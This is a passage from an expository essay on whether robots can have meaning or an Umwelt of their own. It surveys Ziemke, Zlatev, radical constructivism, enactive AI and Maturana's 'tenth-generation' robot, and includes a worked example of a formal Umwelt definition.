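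### A robot that goes to school

Jordan Zlatev, a linguist at Lund University in Sweden, took the opposite view. In *The epigenesis of meaning in human beings, and possibly in robots*, Zlatev (2001) proposed that a robot might develop intentionality, consciousness and meaning by repeating the stages of a child's development. He set three conditions. The robot would have to take part in the social practices of a community, including its language. It would need a body with suitable organs of perception and movement, and systems for motivation, memory and learning. It would also have to acquire its skills in order, with each level growing out of the one below through contact with people and things. He saw no good reason to think that only living things could have intentionality.

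Two laboratories were already doing similar work. Rodney Brooks's group had built Cog, and Hideki Kozima was developing Infanoid. Both were robotic torsos of roughly human size, with arms, hands and a head equipped with stereo vision. They were meant to learn from human carers as infants do, although only their software would develop.

Ziemke rejected the proposal, but first he made the strongest case for it that he could. He imagined a family buying a later model of Cog that has legs and looks like a child. It learns the names of the family, the dog and the things in the house. Nöth would have to say that these words mean something only to the family. The robot then plays with the neighbour's children, picks up words the family never taught it, and perhaps goes to school. Eventually it passes what Stevan Harnad called the Total Turing Test, which requires a machine's speech and physical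 behaviour to be indistinguishable from a human's. By this point it is hard to say whose purposes its words are supposed to refer to.

Ziemke gives two main reasons for still denying that the words mean anything to the robot. One is Searle's Chinese room argument. A man who knows no Chinese could use a rulebook to match Chinese characters by shape and produce sensible answers without understanding any of them. Searle held that no computer program, including a neural network, understands the symbols it processes, and that placing the program in a robot doesn't change this. The schoolchild robot runs on such programs. Ziemke acknowledges that Harnad and Zlatev disagree with Searle about robots.

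Searle's argument differs from the one Ziemke and Sharkey made in 2001. It applies to programs in any kind of body and doesn't mention life-tasks. If it succeeds, there is no reason to ask whether the robot needs anything, but its failure wouldn't weaken Ziemke and Sharkey's case. A more direct reply, based on their case, would have been that a human child who cannot make itself understood may go hungry or be left alone, whereas the robot needs neither food nor company unless someone has designed it to seek them.

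The other reason is the robot's body, which does not grow and whose hardware and software are not integrated as a living body and its nervous system are. It also lacks the sign processes from which a brain forms its counterbody. Ziemke infers that such a robot is unlikely to behave like a human at all. Even if it did, and had an experienced Umwelt, he sees no reason to expect that Umwelt to be human-like. This is persuasive, but it concerns only whether a robot's Umwelt would resemble ours, which is a narrower question than whether anything has meaning for the robot. A bat's body is also very unlike ours, and we do not conclude from this that nothing has meaning for the bat.

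Zlatev soon moved closer to the 2001 argument. In *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value*, he defines meaning by the value that things have for an individual, which depends first on their role in keeping it alive. An artificial system could have meaning only if it had a self-organising body with values of its own. He found this easier to imagine for simulated creatures that evolve by natural selection, where survival is at stake, than for the robots of the time. The robot Kismet, for example, had a motivational system and reacted to people and toys according to what currently "interested" it, but it could not learn, and he denied that it had any real basis for intentionality. In *Meaning = Life (+ Culture)*, Zlatev (2002) goes further and holds that only living systems have intrinsic value, which he considers both necessary and sufficient for meaning. He drew negative conclusions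 for current artificial systems, but put the word "current" in brackets.

### A more natural route

Ziemke left open the possibility of artificial minds. He wrote that a "more natural route" to them would be to try to create artificial autopoietic systems. Such systems would be very unlikely to resemble humans even remotely, but nobody would have to build a body first and then try to develop a mind in it with software. He therefore concluded only that robots will not develop meaning of their own as long as they are allopoietic machines with "dead" bodies and computational control programs.

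This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can put autonomy into a system from outside, if that claim covers everything an engineer might do. It fits the narrower version, based on the example of the first cells, that nobody can add autonomy to a finished machine. An engineer who brought about a self-producing chemical system would not be doing that, and the system would have needs from the moment it began to maintain itself.

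In *Machinery, Intelligence and Our Intentionality*, published in the journal *tripleC*, Schmidt (2006) accused Ziemke and other roboticists of "double talk", saying that they claimed only to be modelling cognition while still hoping to recreate human beings. As evidence against Ziemke, he cited the 2002 paper's statement that if cognition depends on the body, human-like intelligence in artefacts requires human-like bodies. Schmidt objected that this leaves room for recreating the full human intellect, and inferred that Ziemke's long-term goal must be to reconstruct human reality in robots.

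Schmidt is right that the paper leaves room for artificial minds, but Ziemke says so openly. The sentence about human-like bodies states what follows for researchers who want to model human intelligence, and the rest of the paper argues that such a body would not be enough. Schmidt's inference about Ziemke's goal is weaker, since the approach Ziemke recommends leads away from anything human. Schmidt himself held that a mind exists only in relation to other minds, so robotics should begin with communication and could leave the body until later. For Ziemke and Sharkey the body has to come first, because a robot without a living body to maintain would have nothing of its own to communicate about.

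## Ziemke on how a robot constructs its reality, and the debate from 2001 to 2026

In the same year as the *Semiotica* article, Ziemke published *The Construction of "Reality" in the Robot* in a special issue of *Foundations of Science* on radical constructivism. This is the view that a knower builds its knowledge from its own experience rather than copying an independent reality. A robot that learns seems to fit this view, because it comes to deal with walls and lamps through its own sensor readings and movements, without being given a description of the room. If that counts as constructing a reality, the robot might seem to have a world of its own.

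### Fit without resemblance

The philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld coined the name "radical constructivism" in the early 1970s. Riegler (2001) sets out the doctrine in *Towards a Radical Constructivist Understanding of Science*, an introduction to the special issue. Radical constructivists neither assert nor deny that a world exists apart from anyone's mind. They hold that nobody can get outside experience to compare it with such a world, and that we can explain how knowledge arises without making the comparison.

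Part of their argument comes from the physiology of nerves. Johannes Müller's work on the optic nerve had already helped Uexküll develop his idea of the counterworld. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster concluded from such findings that a nerve cell's response depends on how strongly it is excited and does not encode what excited it. Riegler concludes that the mind is "operationally closed", meaning that it deals only with its own states. Maturana compared it to a pilot flying on instruments, who keeps the dials in certain relations to one another and never has to look out of the window. But the mind must still be connected to the world, because the pilot would soon crash if the dials stopped responding to the air outside.

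On this account, knowledge has to fit experience, which for von Glasersfeld means only that the knower notices no discrepancy. The tick's three cues fit mammals in this sense, though they don't resemble mammals.

Opponents ask whether a constructivist can walk through a closed door. Riegler replies that constructing a world is different from constructing it at will. New constructions depend on older ones, and the idea of a door is tied to so many experiences of bumping into things that nobody can revise it in isolation. This explains why adults cannot make the door disappear by thinking differently, but it explains less well why a baby with no idea of doors bumps into one. Radical constructivists decline on principle to explain the baby's collision by saying that the door is really there.

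Riegler counts the psychologist Jean Piaget among the forerunners of constructivism, for his work on how infants construct knowledge. In this tradition, a concept such as "table" develops from many encounters in which sight and touch go together. Something similar could happen in a robot whose distance reading regularly rose just before its bumper closed. The robot would need only a connection that prepared it for the second signal when the first arrived, not a picture of a wall.

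Riegler calls the opposite approach the "PacMan syndrome". A programmer fills an artificial world with items labelled "food" and "enemy" and then calls the agents intelligent for dealing with them. Real predators carry no labels, so an animal has to arrive at the category some other way. Cangelosi and Parisi's mushroom simulation only partly avoided this problem. Its agents evolved their own signals, but the experimenters had already decided which mushrooms were edible.

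Ziemke's article extended this kind of criticism to robotics. As Riegler summarises it, AI had taken realism for granted and built formal devices that only an observer could interpret as models of cognition. Robots that interacted directly with their surroundings were meant to overcome this. Drawing on Uexküll, Maturana and Varela, Ziemke argued that even these robots would not be cognitive as long as researchers stayed committed to "heteronomous computationalism", or control by programs whose rules come from outside.

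### Two kinds of viability

In *Are Robots Embodied?*, which shares passages with his other work of 2001, Ziemke separates two meanings of "viability" to explain why outside rules matter even if a robot has shaped its responses through its own experience. In biology, an organism is viable if it can survive. In constructivism, a concept or a way of behaving is viable if it fits the knower's experience.

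In an organism the two are closely connected. A tick that let go of her twig at the wrong smell would keep landing on cold ground and eventually starve. A robot does not have to keep itself alive, so what counts as a fit depends on the reward or error measure someone else chose.

Ziemke can accept that a robot constructs something. His maze robot found its way using weights that no person wrote, and these suited the corridors without depicting them. But he denies that the robot has any need of its own that the construction must meet.

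Ziemke did not change his mind when robots' bodies were evolved as well. In work published in 2000, Lipson and Pollack let a computer evolve plans for robot bodies and then had the bodies made. Ziemke grants that the plans may have developed outward, like Uexküll's newt. But each actual body was put together from parts, and from then on it could no longer organise itself.

Researchers also meant very different things when they said that a cognitive system must be "embodied". The loosest definition Ziemke discusses, by Quick and Dautenhahn, requires only that a system and its environment can disturb each other's states. Their example was a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which meets the definition because it and the wind disturb each other. Other definitions require a history of adaptation, a physical body, or a body like an animal's in relevant respects. Webb's cricket robot met the last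 requirement in one detail. Its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right sound frequencies.

The strictest notion of embodiment admits only living bodies, and Ziemke thought that the technology of the time could not produce one artificially. Riegler called a system embodied if it had gained competence in the environment where it had developed, and he allowed that a computer program could qualify if it had organised itself. Both men accepted a constructivist account of knowledge but disagreed about software. Accepting constructivism therefore leaves open whether robots can have meaning of their own, and Ziemke's negative answer depends on his further premise about life.

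### Memory that looks ahead

Von Foerster held that computers have storage systems but no memories. Ziemke (2005) connects this view with robotics in *Cybernetics and embodied cognition*. He discusses von Foerster's account of how organisms construct reality and uses a simple robot model to illustrate the idea that memory is constructive and anticipatory.

Human memory is often unreliable as a store, because what comes out differs from what went in. In *Constructive Memory*, an article in the same journal issue, Riegler (2005) describes an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues with people who had once visited Disneyland. Some read an advertisement for the park that featured Bugs Bunny, a Warner Brothers character who would never appear there. Afterwards, 30 per cent of them said they had met him on their visit. The figure rose to 40 per cent when a cardboard Bugs Bunny also stood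 in the room, and it was 8 per cent among people who had seen neither.

Riegler takes such results as evidence that remembering means constructing an experience anew. He compares it to walking a familiar path, where each landmark confirms what the walker already expected. The experiment counts against the idea that memory is a set of intact records. It does not show that people store nothing, since they correctly remembered having been to Disneyland, and something must have lasted from the visit.

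The Khepera in the circle experiment had this other kind of memory, held in weights that suited what it had to do next. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, explored anticipation more directly. They evolved networks that steered a simulated Khepera along corridors and predicted its next sensor readings. They then tried to have the robot drive blindly, using each prediction in place of the real reading. This is hard because an error in one prediction becomes part of the input for the next.

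Prediction also raises a difficulty for Ziemke's claim that only outsiders can judge a robot's success. A robot can continually compare its predictions with its readings and adjust its weights whenever they differ. An engineer chose accurate prediction as the aim, but the robot can check its predictions without an observer. This comes close to what von Glasersfeld meant by fit. It does not give the robot biological viability, because a robot that predicts badly can keep running for as long as its battery lasts.

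Ziemke could build such models without claiming that they had minds. Riegler, Stewart and Ziemke (2013), in *Computation, cognition and constructivism*, point out that for a constructivist, "computational model" can mean a tool for studying cognition, or it can imply that cognition is itself computation. A simulated storm is a model in the first sense, because it is used to study weather but is not itself weather.

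### Life as the pattern for machines

John Stewart, another contributor to the 2001 special issue, contrasted classical cognitive science with "enaction". On the classical view, an artefact's designer gives its symbols their meaning, whereas enaction concerns how a system creates meaning through its own activity.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, brought this approach to AI. They argue that sensors and motors are not enough for intentional agency, roughly the capacity to act for ends of one's own. Their subject is "the systemic organization of life and mind", so a better camera or a more agile body would not by itself supply what is missing. So far they agree with the 2001 article. But they also proposed design principles, which suggests they thought such an agent could be built. Their article is therefore closer to Ziemke's 2002 call for artificial autopoietic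 systems than to the "doomed to fail" of 2001.

Di Paolo (2010) also sought meaning for robots in the continuity of life and mind, the idea that minds develop out of the organisation that already keeps simpler organisms alive. This raises the question of how much of life a robot would have to share. If it needs a metabolism, engineers must first make an organism, but if it needs only the same pattern of organisation, some other material might do. The example of the tick doesn't settle which is true, because a tick's chemistry and organisation always occur together.

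Botelho and colleagues (2015) claim that software can have first-person meaning without being alive, through its goals and capabilities. For example, if a delivery program has the goal of reaching an address and can find a charger, a low battery reading bears on what the program can achieve and what it should do next. The same reading has no such role in a program that lacks the goal or cannot recharge. This dependence on goals and capabilities resembles Uexküll's "tone".

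The program's goal came from outside, but as with the tick's inherited cues, that is not a decisive objection. A more serious objection is that the program loses nothing if the parcel never arrives. Defenders can answer that many human goals can also fail without harm. Losing a friendly game does a chess player no harm, yet a threat to her queen still means something to her. This answer works only if she could care about chess without being a creature with needs, which Ziemke's argument disputes.

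### A robot's Umwelt in four states

These writers disagree about what meaning requires. There is a second dispute about the word "Umwelt" itself. Ay and Löhr (2016) define a robot's Umwelt mathematically. For a world with finitely many states, one can write a definition of this kind with two functions. Let s(w) be the robot's sensor reading in state w, and let t(w, a) be the state that follows when the robot performs action a. Now sort the states into as few groups as possible, so that any two states w and v in the same group meet both conditions:

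s(w) = s(v)

t(w, a) and t(v, a) lie in the same group, for every action a

The groups then mark every difference in the world that the robot could detect by sensing and moving. Suppose a robot stands in front of either a fixed wall or a lightweight box that slides out of range when pushed.

| State | Reading | After "forward" | After "back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from wall | 0 | Near wall | Far from wall |
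| Near wall | 1 | Near wall | Far from wall |
| Far from box | 0 | Near box | Far from box |
| Near box | 1 | Far from box | Far from box |

Sorting the states by sensor reading alone gives two groups, "near" and "far". Driving forward from "near wall" leaves the reading at 1, while doing so from "near box" drops it to 0, so these two states must go into different groups. The two "far" states must then be separated too, because driving forward from them now leads to different groups. The robot ends up with four groups, although its sensor has only two readings.

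Hanging a picture on the wall adds no group if it changes neither the readings nor the effects of any movement. The example also shows why Uexküll needed actions as well as perceptions, since the robot can tell the box from the wall only by pushing.

Uexküll might have disliked two features of this sorting. First, it depends on the robot's sensors and motors and ignores its controller, so a robot that never reacts to the difference between box and wall gets the same four groups as one that does. The Umwelt of Uexküll's tick contained only what she responded to. Second, an outsider does the sorting, using a full list of states. The result shows which differences are available to the robot, but not whether any of them matters to it.

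Feiten (2020), in *Frontiers in Psychology*, holds that only a reading that stresses subjective experience fits Uexküll. Uexküll's insistence that an animal is the operator of a machine, and his invitation to step inside its bubble, are good evidence for this view. His discussion of the tick, which left her sensations aside, is evidence against it. If Feiten is right, the four groups describe the limits of a possible Umwelt but leave open whether there is one. A robotics researcher could accept that and still use the groups to compare what different robots can detect.

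### Maturana's tenth-generation robot

Ziemke had relied on Maturana's theory to deny robots meaning of their own, but Maturana himself was surprisingly relaxed about what robots might do. *Antroporrobótica, robótica de décima geração e habitar humano* (Muñoz-Cristi, 2026) presents a conversation with Maturana held about nineteen years earlier. The English version appeared in *Constructivist Foundations* 21(1) in 2025, with nine commentaries.

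Maturana thought engineers could build a robot that worked like a nervous system, though not like a living being. He called it a "tenth-generation" computer. Its core would be a closed network of elements, such as non-linear oscillators, that continually change one another's activity. This core would connect to the robot's body at the sensors and motors, and each encounter with the surroundings could alter the network's structure. The network would hold no representation of the world, because Maturana thought no nervous system does.

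Maturana expected language to arise from joint activity. If two robots meet while carrying objects from one place to another, and both can change through their encounters, they may come to coordinate the carrying. With enough flexibility, they may go on to coordinate their coordination, which Maturana regarded as the beginning of language. He agreed that the robots would have to go to school and meet other robots there. In 2002, Ziemke had imagined a robot at school and denied that its words would mean anything to it.

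Maturana said that cognition and knowledge are attributions by an observer, in robots and animals alike. In his view, an organism and its surroundings trigger changes in each other's structure, but neither receives a meaning. Taken strictly, this removes the contrast between animals and robots on which Ziemke relied. If a tick's nervous system contains only changes of activity, then "mammal" and "food" are an observer's descriptions, just as "obstacle" is for the robot. Ziemke can keep the contrast by locating meaning in the whole living animal, which has to maintain itself, rather than in its nerves.

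Maturana did recognise a difference of that sort. He said that even bacteria approach what preserves their living and move away from what endangers it. He also noted that each neuron generates its own energy, while a robot needs a battery. When discussing the dangers of robots, he said the fundamental question was where the "fuse" is, the part that fails beyond some limit and makes the robot die. A fuse would give the robot a limit of its own, but it would not give the robot a need, because anyone with a spare can replace it.

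In one of the nine commentaries, *The Easy Problem of Conscious, Emotioning-Languaging Robots*, Villalobos and Cea (2025) argue that Maturana and Muñoz-Cristi have not considered how to generate feeling, so the robots may be zombies in the philosopher David Chalmers's sense, beings that behave as if conscious but have no experience. Maturana had defined emotions as kinds of behaviour towards others, not feelings, so a robot could satisfy his definition and still be a zombie.

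That would be enough for anyone who shares Feiten's reading of Uexküll to deny the robot an Umwelt. Ziemke's argument doesn't depend on the zombies. By Maturana's own description, the robot would work like a nervous system without being alive, so it would lack the life in which, for Ziemke, a cue could play a part.
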